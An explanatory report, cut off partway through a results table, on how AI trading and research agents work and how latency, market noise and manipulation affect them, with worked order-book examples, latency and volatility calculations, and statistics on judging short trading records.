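# Latency, noise and manipulation risk in AI trading and market research agents

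## How trading and research agents work in a market

An AI trading agent is a program that reads information about a market, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the orders itself. Programs have traded on exchanges for decades, mostly by fixed rules. The newer LLM agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can take instructions in plain English, read news and company filings as well as prices, and act through software tools. A research agent reads the same material but writes a report or a forecast instead of placing a trade. Since May 2026, ordinary customers of a large American broker have been able to give a trading agent an account with real money in it.

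Trading and research agents can fail in the same ways as other software, but the market adds other kinds of failure. An agent can act on a price that has already moved (latency), on a price movement that carries no information (noise), or on a signal that somebody has faked (manipulation). Telling these apart requires some understanding of how prices form.

### The order book

On most stock exchanges nobody announces the price of a share. Traders send in offers, and the exchange keeps the unfilled ones in a list, the order book. An offer to buy is a bid and an offer to sell is an ask. Suppose the book for one small company looks like this:

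| Shares wanted | Bid | Ask | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $10.00 | $10.02 | 200 |
| 400 | $9.99 | $10.03 | 300 |
| 600 | $9.97 | $10.05 | 500 |

If the best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.02, the spread between them is two cents. A price chart usually shows the price of the last trade or the midpoint, $10.01, but there may be no one willing to trade at either price now.

A market order specifies a quantity and is filled at whatever prices are available in the order book, starting with the best. Suppose an agent sends a market order to buy 800 shares, and the exchange fills 200 at $10.02, 300 at $10.03 and the last 300 at $10.05. The agent pays $8,028, or $10.035 a share, which is $12 more than it would expect from multiplying the best ask by 800. The order also raises the lowest ask to $10.05 and the midpoint to $10.025. This change is the order's price impact, and it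 happens even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. With a limit of $10.03, the agent would have bought 500 shares, and its order for the other 300 would have stayed in the book as the new best bid. It would have paid less per share but bought fewer shares than it wanted.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that quote a bid and an ask at the same time and profit from the spread between them. A market maker that buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02 earns two cents a share if the price doesn't move between the two trades. Its main risk is trading with someone who knows something it does not, so market makers widen their spreads or withdraw their quotes when they are unsure. Liquidity, meaning how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far, depends heavily on market makers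 continuing to quote. If every level of the book above held ten times as many shares, the whole 800-share order would have gone through at $10.02.

If the agent bought its 800 shares with the market order and immediately sold them into the bids, it would receive $7,993 and lose $35, a little over 0.4 percent, even though the company's value had not changed. An agent that made this round trip every trading day would lose its entire stake in less than a year. The cost is much smaller for a large American stock, which has a far deeper order book.

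### From data to order and back

An LLM agent works in a loop in which software fetches quotes, account balances and headlines and adds them to the model's input as text. At Robinhood, this happens through the Model Context Protocol, which The Information describes as a standard that lets authorized agents use outside data and services. The model sees only snapshots of the market, not a live view, so the ask of $10.02 was right when the server replied but may have changed since.

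The model then generates text, usually some reasoning followed by a structured request such as "buy 800 shares at market". Academic designs often split this step among several agents, so one decision can take a chain of model calls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 published designs and describes the recent pattern as a team of analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents that jointly process the data. Seven of the 15 designs have public code, but none of the seven releases includes the part that executes an order, so anyone who wants to trade with one has to build that part.

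The order next goes to the broker, which checks it and passes it on. American retail brokers often send small orders to a wholesale market maker instead of an exchange. That firm bases its prices on the best exchange quotes, so the order book still roughly determines what the customer pays.

Last, the agent records what it now holds, and small errors start to compound at this step. For example, the limit order at $10.03 bought 500 shares. If the agent's notes show 800, a later instruction to sell everything will produce an order for 800 shares, 300 more than the account holds. Careful builders make the software read the position from the broker on every pass and never rely on the model's memory.

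The loop then starts again, either when the customer asks or on a timer. In September Robinhood (2026) announced Loops, a feature that will turn a strategy into a standing instruction. For instance, the agent could check the market each morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or run overnight.

### Rules, learned policies and language models

Suppose a share falls 4 percent in a morning, and three different programs are watching it.

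A fixed-rule algorithm might buy a stock when its price is 3 percent below its 20-day average and sell when the price returns to that average. Because the rule doesn't use news, the algorithm would buy even if an accounting scandal had caused the fall. But anyone can read and test the rule, the same inputs always give the same order, and the calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second.

A reinforcement-learning trader starts without a rule. Its designers choose a reward, typically the gain or loss at each step after costs:

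reward = shares held × change in price − cost of trading

A training program then adjusts the trader's policy, a function from the state of the market to an action, over many simulated steps to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. Whether the trader buys after a 4 percent fall depends on what earned rewards in the training data. The finished policy is fast but hard to interpret, and it has little basis for choosing an action when the market does something the training data did not contain.

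An LLM agent's main advantage over the other two is that it can look up why the share fell. This takes seconds or minutes, and the agent may answer differently on two runs with the same inputs. Its builders usually did not train the underlying model to make money in markets, so its habits come from the text it learned from. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching an agent built on Claude how he thinks about risk, entry signals and position size, then gave it $100,000 of simulated money. The agent kept drifting toward blue chips and other S&P 500 stocks, which most published financial advice favors, and Nesler had to push it repeatedly toward the riskier trades he wanted. When strong earnings sent Nvidia's stock up, the agent generated arguments for and against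 chasing the rise, and stayed out. People can inspect these arguments, which a fixed rule would not produce, but the arguments don't prove what drove the agent's choice.

This approach is generally too slow for very short-term trading. Annanay Kapila, a former quantitative trader who now runs the derivatives exchange QFEX, told the same newspaper that nobody asks a language model where a stock will be one second from now. Builders can partly get around this limit by combining the types. Robinhood's launch announcement (2026) suggested that a customer's agent could test a "buy oversold stocks" strategy on past prices and then deploy it to run automatically. In this setup, the slow model can pick the strategy while ordinary code handles the timing.

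A research agent produces a rating, a price forecast, a summary of a filing, or a list of signals, but does not place orders. Wang and Saxena distinguish trader agents, which execute decisions to buy, hold or sell, from "alpha miners", which search text and numbers for anything that predicts returns (called an alpha) and often pass it to a trader agent. Research can therefore lead directly to a trade. Robinhood plans to sell its customers' agents subscriptions to data and tools from 11 outside companies. One of them charges $8 a month to track the stories spreading on social media about thousands of American stocks. An error in such a feed would reach every subscriber's agent.

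### Who uses them in late 2026

Retail customers have been the first to adopt trading agents. Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026, initially for shares only, and had added options and crypto by the end of July. The customer opens and funds a separate account and connects an agent of their choice, which can then trade without a person approving each transaction. Under the launch terms, the customer bears the risk of every order the agent places.

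Press and academic reports put the number of these accounts at more than 150,000, a figure Wang and Saxena repeat. Robinhood said in its 29 September statement that over 150,000 customers had opened an agentic account since launch. It has not said how many of the accounts hold money or trade regularly.

Growth has been quick. The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts for early July, and Robinhood (2026) reported nearly 100,000 customers in its second-quarter results of 29 July. Those customers held small sums in their agentic accounts, just over $100 million in total or roughly $1,000 each, on a platform with $369 billion in assets at the end of June. Robinhood's (2026) monthly figures show 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September, so at most about half of one percent of them had tried the product. The company also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million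 times a day. That would be about 200 uses a day for each of 150,000 accounts, but the figure does not measure trading, since a use may be only a price check.

Robinhood Agents, announced in September as "coming soon", will require less skill. A customer will name an agent in the Robinhood app, pick a model from one of several AI companies and set a strategy. Customers will have to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. The Los Angeles Times reports that the crypto exchanges OKX, Bybit and Kraken and the prediction market Polymarket have built interfaces for agents. These companies have an obvious motive, because bots trade often and an exchange earns from volume whether or not the customer makes money. Kapila doubts that such bots will work at scale for retail traders, partly because prediction-market contracts are often thinly traded, which makes them more like the small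 order book described above than the market for a large stock.

Banks and asset managers describe a much more cautious use of AI. *AI in Trading* (2026) is a review based on discussions with practitioners at member firms of the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that sets standards of conduct for wholesale markets. These firms mostly use AI in small modules inside larger trading systems, to forecast price or volume, estimate liquidity, or recommend a trading venue. A conventional program then does the trading, with human supervision and checks outside the AI. The review found no fully autonomous trading systems, and FMSB understood that firms did not use generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading at all. The review lists report writing as a support use, separate from trading.

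These are the firms' own accounts of themselves, and the review dates from February, so it may be out of date. But attitudes had not obviously changed by late November, when St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported for the trade publication Risk.net that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious stake in that forecast, but it fits with what the standards board heard. The odd result is that the people giving language models the most freedom to trade have the fewest systems for supervising them.

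### Latency, noise and manipulation

In the earlier order book example, another buyer has just bought 800 shares, pushing the best ask from $10.02 to $10.05.

Latency is the time from an event in the market to the agent's order reaching the market. Suppose an agent fetches the quote just before that purchase, spends twenty seconds working through a company filing, and then sends a market order to buy. The $10.02 price was correct when the agent read it. By the time the order arrives, the price is stale, because the market has moved while the agent still relies on it, and the agent pays $10.05 or more. Robinhood warns customers in its disclosures that agents may act on "incomplete or outdated information."

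Noise is price movement that carries no information about value or about the next price. Suppose the buyer of the 800 shares was a pension fund investing its monthly contributions, which it would have done that day whatever the news. A second agent sees the price of $10.05, takes the three-cent rise as a sign that somebody has good news about the company, and buys. Its data were current and accurate, but the rise carried no information about the company.

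Manipulation means orders, trades or statements intended to give others a false picture of supply, demand or value. According to Wang and Saxena, a fake press release in 2000 about Emulex, a maker of network equipment, cost the company $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. The investors who sold were acting on a recent, clear document that its author had written to deceive them.

Distinguishing latency, noise and manipulation matters because a fix for one can make another worse. A faster agent loses less to stale prices, but it can also sell in response to a hoax before anyone has had time to deny it. More observations reduce the effect of noise, because unrelated movements tend to cancel out over a long enough record, but they do little against someone who can plant the same false story in five places. An agent that sees only prices often cannot tell which problem it has. A rise from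 $10.02 to $10.05 looks the same whether the buyer was a pension fund, an investor with real news, or someone hoping that other people's agents would follow.

All of these mistakes cost more in a market than in most other work, because the counterparty can profit from the agent's error and the agent can usually undo a trade only by making a new one at whatever price is then available in the order book.

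## Delay between a price and the trade made on it

In the last example, an agent read an ask of $10.02, spent twenty seconds on a company filing, and paid $10.05 or more. The ask could also have fallen in those twenty seconds, and then the agent would have paid less than it expected. Whether delay costs money on average depends on why the price moved and what kind of order the agent was using.

### Where the time goes

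The latency of an LLM agent is the sum of several delays:

latency = wait for the next check + data feed + retrieval + model inference + messages between agents + broker and exchange

The data feed usually adds the shortest of these delays. American exchanges send quotes directly to firms that pay for them, and to a consolidated feed that combines the quotes of all exchanges. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), direct customers saw a new quote within tens of microseconds (millionths of a second), while users of the consolidated feed waited about 1,128 microseconds in a sample from 2015 and 2016. The consolidated feed has since become faster. The gap is worth a lot of money to some trading firms, but it would make almost no difference to an LLM agent.

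The next delay after retrieval is model inference, the time the model takes to read its input and produce an answer. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that even lightweight language models take hundreds of milliseconds, and stronger models can take far longer. In tests in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, needed about 19 seconds per response just to choose the next move in a simple game. These times add up in a team of agents, because a manager agent can't weigh an analyst agent's report until it is finished. Wang and Saxena found this communication overhead in 10 of the 15 designs they reviewed. The last steps are the broker's checks and the exchange's matching, which normally take well under a second for a heavily traded stock.

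Part of an agent's delay is the wait for its next check of the market, which a faster model does not shorten. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which tests trading agents on past prediction-market data, calls its LLM agent once every 300 seconds. News that breaks at a random moment therefore takes 150 seconds on average to reach the model, and can take up to 300.

An agent can react quickly and still trade on old data. Suppose news breaks at 9:58:00. The agent's data provider last updated its quote at 10:00:00, the agent retrieves that quote at 10:00:30 and answers at 10:00:50, and the order reaches the market one second later. The agent's reaction time was 20 seconds, but when the order arrived, the price it relied on was 51 seconds old and the latency from the news to the order was 171 seconds. In their game tests, Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish response latency, the time from an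 observation to the model's response, from action age, the time from the observation to when the action takes effect. The outcome depends on the state of the game at that later moment. A trading agent can work out how old its price is only if each quote has a timestamp.

Wang and Saxena provide the best available measurement of how long a whole decision takes. They timed TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design in which a team of agents debates each trade. They ran the public release from start to finish five times in its fastest configuration, with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning. The median run took more than 240 seconds, which they call a lower bound. The figure also excludes time at the broker and the exchange, because the release has no code for sending orders. However, five runs of one program are a small sample, and a design that makes a single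 model call would be much faster.

### How far a price moves in four minutes

If successive price movements are independent of one another, their variances add up over time. The variance after 240 seconds is then 240 times the variance after one second, and the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of a typical move, grows with the square root of the delay:

typical move = annual volatility × √(delay ÷ trading time in a year)

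Annual volatility is the standard deviation of a stock's returns over a year, and 30 percent is an ordinary value for a single large company. The American stock market is open for 23,400 seconds a day on about 252 days a year, or 5,896,800 seconds. For a delay of 240 seconds this gives

0.30 × √(240 ÷ 5,896,800) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.19 percent, which is 19 cents on a $100 share. The table applies the same formula to the latencies that Wang and Saxena give for conventional styles of trading, which they took from earlier literature.

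| Trading style or system | Typical latency | Typical move in that time |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | under 0.0001 s | under 0.0002% |
| Algorithmic trading | under 0.1 s | under 0.004% |
| Intraday trading | about 1 s | about 0.01% |
| Daily or swing trading | about 10 s | about 0.04% |
| TradingAgents | over 240 s | over 0.19% |

Traders in the 350 largest London stocks paid an average effective spread of just over 0.03 percent in 2015, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The effective spread measures what traders pay relative to the midpoint, and the average gives more weight to heavily traded stocks. So for a large stock, the typical move during one TradingAgents decision is about six times the spread. For the small company in the earlier order book, with a two-cent spread on a $10 share, the move is about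 equal to the spread.

The formula assumes constant volatility, but prices move more just after the open and much more after important news. The 0.19 percent figure may therefore be too high for a quiet lunchtime and far too low in the minutes when an agent is most likely to trade. Because the typical move grows with the square root of the delay, cutting the delay from 240 seconds to 60 only halves the move.

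If the agent's decision to buy is unrelated to how the price moves in the next four minutes, the price is about as likely to fall as to rise. Over many trades, the 19-cent overpayments and underpayments therefore tend to cancel out, and multiplying 0.19 percent by the number of trades would greatly overstate the cost of the delay.

The differences between the price an agent sees and the price it trades at don't cancel out when the price move during the delay is related to the trade. This can happen when the agent buys on good news that others are also reading, because their buying raises the price before the agent's order arrives. It also happens when the agent has left an order in the order book.

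### Being picked off

Suppose an agent has a standing order to buy at $10.00, and an announcement changes what the share is worth. If the new value is $9.80, a faster trader sells to the agent at $10.00 before the agent can cancel the order, and the agent loses 20 cents a share. If the new value is $10.20, nobody will sell at $10.00, so the order stays unfilled and the agent gains nothing. If good and bad news are equally likely, the agent loses 10 cents a share on average. Traders call the faster trader's sale sniping, or picking off a stale quote.

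Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that sniping results from how exchanges work, and would happen even if every firm had the same speed and information. Their model has one asset, whose value is public, and several fast trading firms. One firm posts a bid and an ask around that value, and the others look for a chance to trade against those quotes.

Investors arrive at random and buy or sell one share each, for reasons of their own. Each pays half the spread to the quoting firm. Occasionally, public news makes the share's value jump by more than half the spread, and all the fast firms see it at the same instant. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its old quote, and every other firm sends an order to trade at that quote. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so with N equally fast firms, including the quoting firm, the probability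 that another firm's order arrives before the cancellation is (N − 1) ÷ N.

A firm can choose between quoting and sniping, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well. In the simple case where all jumps are the same size, this happens when

investor arrivals × half the spread = jumps × (size of jump − half the spread)

Suppose 100 investors arrive each hour, and the value jumps by 10 cents ten times an hour. Half the spread is then about 0.9 cents. Investors pay a total of 91 cents an hour, which equals the total profit available from trading on stale quotes. With five fast firms, the quoting firm collects the 91 cents, gives up 73 cents by losing four out of five races, and keeps 18 cents. Each of the other four firms wins a fifth of the races and also makes 18 cents. In this model, nobody has private information and quoting has no other costs, so the spread would fall to zero without sniping.

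Firms then spend the profits on speed. A firm that stops investing in faster links loses every race, so they all keep spending until the cost cancels out the gains. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms would be better off if they all stopped, but any firm that stopped alone would lose out. Investors pay for the race through the spread.

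Aquilina and colleagues extended the model to include a slow firm that quotes. Faster firms hit its stale quotes every time, so at the spread in the example it earns 91 cents an hour from investors and loses the same amount to the faster firms. An LLM agent that leaves orders in the book is at best in this position. If it offers a better price than the fast firms to attract more trades, it should expect to lose money, even if its estimate of the company's value was sensible when it placed the order.

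As a remedy, Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price. This would help even a very slow agent, because several fast firms that wanted its stale quote would have to outbid one another in the same auction, which would push the price toward the new value.

Aquilina and colleagues measured how much sniping happens using data that had not been available before. Ordinary order book records show only the messages that changed the book, so they include the winner of a race but not the losers. They used a legal information request to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders and cancellations that came too late. The sample covered 43 trading days and 2.2 billion messages, according to a summary from the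 National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth lost money when measured against the price one second later. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. Everyone else supplied 58 percent of the quotes traded in races but took only 20 percent of them, so on the whole the slower participants paid the faster ones.

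Together, these small sums came to roughly half a basis point (0.005 percent) of trading volume. The researchers estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17 percent, and that the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide were about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and the data are now eleven years old.

Half a basis point on a $1,000 order is five cents, so an ordinary customer whose agent sends market orders can mostly ignore the cost of the race for speed. An agent with a standing order is worse off because its losses are concentrated in the moments when news breaks. *Engineered Simultaneity* cites evidence from dark pools, which are private trading venues that take their prices from a public exchange. When those prices were stale, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of the trade 96 to 99 percent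 of the time.

Defenders of fast trading reply that speed also improves liquidity. A market maker that can cancel within microseconds takes less risk on each quote and can quote a narrower spread. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has lowered trading costs, but note that most of the decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds.

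These findings are compatible. Replacing a human market maker with a computer reduces the number of stale quotes, which benefits everyone who trades. Once all the market makers are computers, further speed mainly affects which of them wins. In the model above, making every firm twice as fast would not change the spread.

### Agents that hold for days

Many retail agents do not compete on speed. For an agent that plans to hold its shares for a week, a delay of a few minutes is unimportant only if it barely changes the price the agent pays, the agent will not need to sell in a hurry, and its reason for trading still holds when the order arrives.

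The argument is mostly right about buying. At 30 percent volatility, the typical move over five trading days is 4.2 percent, about 22 times the typical move over four minutes. An agent that buys because a company looks cheap against ten years of earnings loses almost nothing by waiting four minutes.

Experiments with LLM agents find that delay hurts performance, but they don't measure how much performance is lost per minute. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents on live stock and prediction-market prices and found that delaying their actions systematically lowered their performance. That analysis was meant to show that the agents were not guessing at random. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared assumptions about execution in a test platform called TradeArena. When latency was constrained, the average return fell from 0.423 to 0.330, the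 fill rate (the share of the ordered quantity that traded) fell from 88 to 72 percent, and slippage costs rose by about half. These are averages over three random seeds, and the paper warns against reading its weekly tests as evidence about trading in milliseconds.

Delay is a different problem when an agent is selling in a shock, because there is less reason to expect the price moves during the delay to cancel out. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) distinguishes low latency from high-frequency trading, defining low latency as the ability to execute quickly, however long the trader has held the position. Suppose an agent is supposed to sell if a share falls 5 percent, but it checks the price every five minutes and takes four minutes to decide. It could act nine minutes after the price crosses that level. If the shock has raised annualized volatility to 150 percent,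 the typical further move in nine minutes is about 1.4 percent. A standing instruction with the broker, or a halt that bypasses the model, avoids most of this wait.

A faster exit isn't always better, though. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, report that the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The market recovered soon after the denial. An agent that needed four minutes to act on the tweet would have sold after the fall, quite possibly during the recovery, while one that never read the news could have kept its shares. If many agents sell within seconds, they can also deepen the fall.

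The assumption about the reason for trading fails most clearly when the reason is news. Suppose an announcement makes a $100 share worth $102, and half of the remaining gap closes every minute as other traders buy. After four minutes the price is about $101.88, leaving only about 12 cents of the $2 gain. Real prices may adjust faster or slower. *Fake News, Real Crashes* judges, without measuring it, that agents that make many model calls and need minutes per decision trade after the advantage has decayed, so its test agent makes only one call.

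An agent that buys at $101.88 after seeing a quote of $100 pays close to a fair price, so the trade isn't necessarily bad. The larger danger is that it sizes the order as if the price were still $100, and so buys far more than a 12-cent advantage could justify. Fetching a new quote just before ordering would catch this. A limit price of, say, $100.50 would too, but an ordinary limit order that doesn't fill stays in the book, where faster traders can trade against it once its price is out of date. An "immediate or cancel" order avoids both problems, because it immediately trades whatever it can at the limit or better and cancels the rest.

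How much a delay matters therefore depends on how quickly the reason for the trade goes out of date, not on the holding period. An agent can easily hold a position for a month because of news that the price fully reflected within a minute.

### Thinking longer or acting sooner

Using a faster model shortens the delay, but faster models are usually weaker. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off with a simulated exchange called HFTBench, which replayed second-by-second data for Nvidia and Amazon from 5 August 2024 and gave each agent $10,000. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices passed 2 percent, every agent received the same information and had to decide what to do. The exchange then ranked the agents by response time and gave the faster ones better prices.

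All the agents used Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers sped up the models by storing the parameters with fewer bits, which makes the arithmetic faster but less accurate.

| Model | Latency | Daily return |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers at 4-bit | 713 ms | 26.5% |
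| 14 billion, two fifths of layers at 4-bit | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Speeding up the larger model helped until its decisions began to get worse. The smaller model lost money, and lost more when it was faster. Kang and colleagues say this is because quicker responses don't help if the decisions are poor, and can even increase the rate of loss.

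The returns are not believable as a forecast. A strategy that made 26 percent a day would turn $10,000 into more than $1 million in 20 trading days. The test covers only two stocks on a single day, during a worldwide sell-off, and the researchers wrote the pricing rule that set the cost of each delay. An agent that takes 713 milliseconds would lose a real 10-microsecond race to every serious competitor. The experiment is better evidence of how the trade-off works than of where the best balance lies.

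Later work has mostly used games, which researchers can pause to compare results. Pan and colleagues built 180 tasks from six types of game, including Snake and Tetris, and ran them with the game either paused or still moving while the model computed its next move. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, a faster and simpler decision model, in five of the six game types when the games paused, but scored 1.51 out of 100 to Jev's 13.51 when they kept running. Speed alone was not enough here either, as a smaller version of Jev answered in less than half a second but scored only 4.01.

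*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) points out that a simulation which freezes during inference can overestimate slow planners. To correct for this, the paper converts the model's thinking time into simulator frames and advances the simulation by that many. A backtest has the same flaw if it fills an order at the price the agent read. With TradingAgents, for example, it in effect stops the market for the four minutes the agents spend debating. A similar correction is to fill the order at the market price after the delay.

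Training may also contribute to the problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) argues that LLM agents do badly under time pressure because they learned in environments that didn't change until they acted. It proposes training them against a running clock, with time pressure that starts low and increases.

Other researchers divide the work between a slow model and a fast one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) runs the two in parallel, so that one can plan at length while the other acts in time. Pan and colleagues instead let GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. After two rounds, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without any calls to the slower model during play. *Agentic Trading* recommends a similar division for trading, in which simple rules or small networks, rather than language models, handle decisions that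 need a response in milliseconds. The fast part can then respond within the time the market allows, but only to situations the slow part has planned for.

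## Random price movement and what a trading record can prove

An agent with no delay would still lose money if it traded on noise, meaning price movements that carry no information. The agent in the earlier example did this when it bought because a pension fund had pushed the price up. One such mistake costs little. It is harder to tell how often an agent makes it, because random price movements can make a bad agent's results look good for months.

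### What counts as noise

In *Noise* (1986), the economist Fischer Black argued that people are right to expect a profit from trading on information but wrong to expect one from trading on noise as if it were information. He thought people trade on noise partly because they like trading, and partly because there is so much noise that they mistake it for information.

He also thought markets needed noise traders. Someone who knows something about a company will suspect that anyone willing to take the other side of a trade knows something too, and may decide not to trade. Noise traders give informed traders someone to trade with and, as a group, usually lose money to them.

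Black pointed out that trading on information that a price already reflects is just like trading on noise. This matters for LLM agents because they mostly read public news. A report that earnings beat expectations may be accurate and still not help an agent predict where the price will go next.

Noise is different from risk, which is uncertainty about what an investment will return. A drug company's shares may double or halve when trial results arrive, and that movement reflects information even though nobody could predict it. Investors can expect a reward for bearing some risks, so an agent that trades on noise may still make money if it also takes a lot of risk in a rising market.

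A data error is an incorrect record, such as a feed showing $10.50 for a trade that took place at $10.05. Checking a second source can reveal the error, but it can't reveal whether the $10.05 price was noise, because the trade really happened at that price and every accurate source will show it.

A model's answers also vary from run to run, even when the market data are identical. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the same models produced very different sequences of trades on the same data, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from their answers. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested models in simulated trading periods of about a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the test's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

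### What it costs to trade on noise

If an agent's signals are pure noise, the shares it buys do about as well on average as the shares it sells. Its trades then gain nothing on average before costs, but it pays part of the spread on each one, even if the broker charges no commission and no counterparty has better information.

yearly cost ≈ times the portfolio is replaced × cost of one sale and one purchase

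If each trade costs 0.05 percent, replacing the whole portfolio costs 0.1 percent. An agent that does this once a week loses about 5 percent a year to trading costs, and one that does it every trading day loses about 22 percent.

Trading costs can also cancel the gain from a real signal. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rate the tone of headlines about 56 large American companies. The ratings predicted the next day's returns very slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.021 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). However, 82 percent of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, so a cost of only 0.027 percent per trade would have erased the gain.

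### How long a record has to be

Black warned that a portfolio's actual return is a very noisy estimate of its expected return, which makes it hard to show that anyone has an edge. The Sharpe ratio helps to show how hard. It measures return relative to risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Investors usually state the Sharpe ratio per year. If cash pays 4 percent, a fund that earns 10 percent a year with a standard deviation of 12 percent has a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 sustained over many years is very good.

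The t-statistic divides a measured average by its standard error, the typical size of the error that luck introduces. Researchers commonly look for a t-statistic of at least 2, because luck alone produces a value that far from zero only about one time in 20. The standard error of an average annual return shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

| True Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t reaches 2 |
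|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | about 5 months |

A 30-day trial of a very good agent, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, gives an expected t of about 0.3. After four years, the expected t is about 2, which only just meets the test's threshold. The agent then has a 50 percent chance of passing, because luck is as likely to lower its result as to raise it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about eight years of trading.

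Recording the balance every minute improves the estimate of volatility, but the average return depends on the first balance, the last balance and the time between them. More frequent data therefore don't shorten the time needed to estimate the average return.

The same formula implies that a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a 95 percent interval about four units wide. Wang found a median width of 3.9 across 26 runs. A measured ratio of 1.5 could therefore come from an agent with a true ratio anywhere from about −0.5 to 3.5. The interval can also be too narrow, because the formula assumes fairly steady risk. An agent that makes many small gains and occasionally takes a huge loss can show an excellent ratio until the first such loss.

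One good month proves little about a trading agent. The Los Angeles Times followed Jake Nesler's agent, whose simulated account gained about 7 percent in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5 percent. The account also had drawdowns of up to 22 percent during that time. The newspaper does not give the account's volatility, but a drawdown of that size within 30 days is typical when annual volatility is about 60 percent. At that volatility, 30-day returns have a standard deviation of about 17 percent, so the agent's 2.5-point lead over the index has a t-statistic of about 0.15.

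An agent with no skill would do at least this well about 44% of the time. If Nesler's agent kept up the same lead, it would need roughly 15 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Nesler seems to have understood this, since he said "anybody could do that with dumb luck on options" and would not recommend giving the agent real money.

He also gave it about $30 to bet on the prediction market Kalshi. It won around 60 percent of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost everything. A trader can win most bets and still lose money if the losses are bigger than the wins. For example, winning $1 on each of 60 bets and losing $2 on each of 40 leaves a loss of $20.

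### The best of many

Nesler tuned his agent before its good month, and people are more likely to hear about a success than a failure. Both facts make a record look better than it is.

Suppose 150,000 agents, about the number of agentic accounts at Robinhood, have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the index in any month. If their results are independent, about 146 will beat it ten months in a row, and their owners could truthfully publish those records. Some people do lie about their returns. The Los Angeles Times describes a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that claimed a return of 5,860 percent in two days on Polymarket and was later debunked by another account.

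The expected t-statistic of the best agent rises with the number of agents, even if none of them has any skill:

| Agents without skill | Expected t of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 21 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Over 30 days, a t of 1.9 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 6.6, which would look exceptional on a leaderboard. Results are inflated in the same way when one person tries 21 prompts and keeps the best. The inflation is smaller when the agents hold similar portfolios, because they have good and bad luck together. The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new days, excluding the days used to select it.

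### Live competitions

Researchers and companies run agents in live markets partly because tests on past data can be distorted by look-ahead leakage, in which the system already has information about what happened next. But most live records are short because each trading day happens only once.

Alpha Arena is the best-known contest. The research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money on 18 October 2025 and let them trade without human input for 17 days. They traded perpetual contracts on six cryptocurrencies, according to MENA Startup Digest's *DeepSeek AI Leads Live Crypto Trading Contest As GPT-5 Posts Heavy Losses*. A perpetual contract is a bet on a price with no expiry date, and traders often use borrowed money to enlarge it. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

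| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
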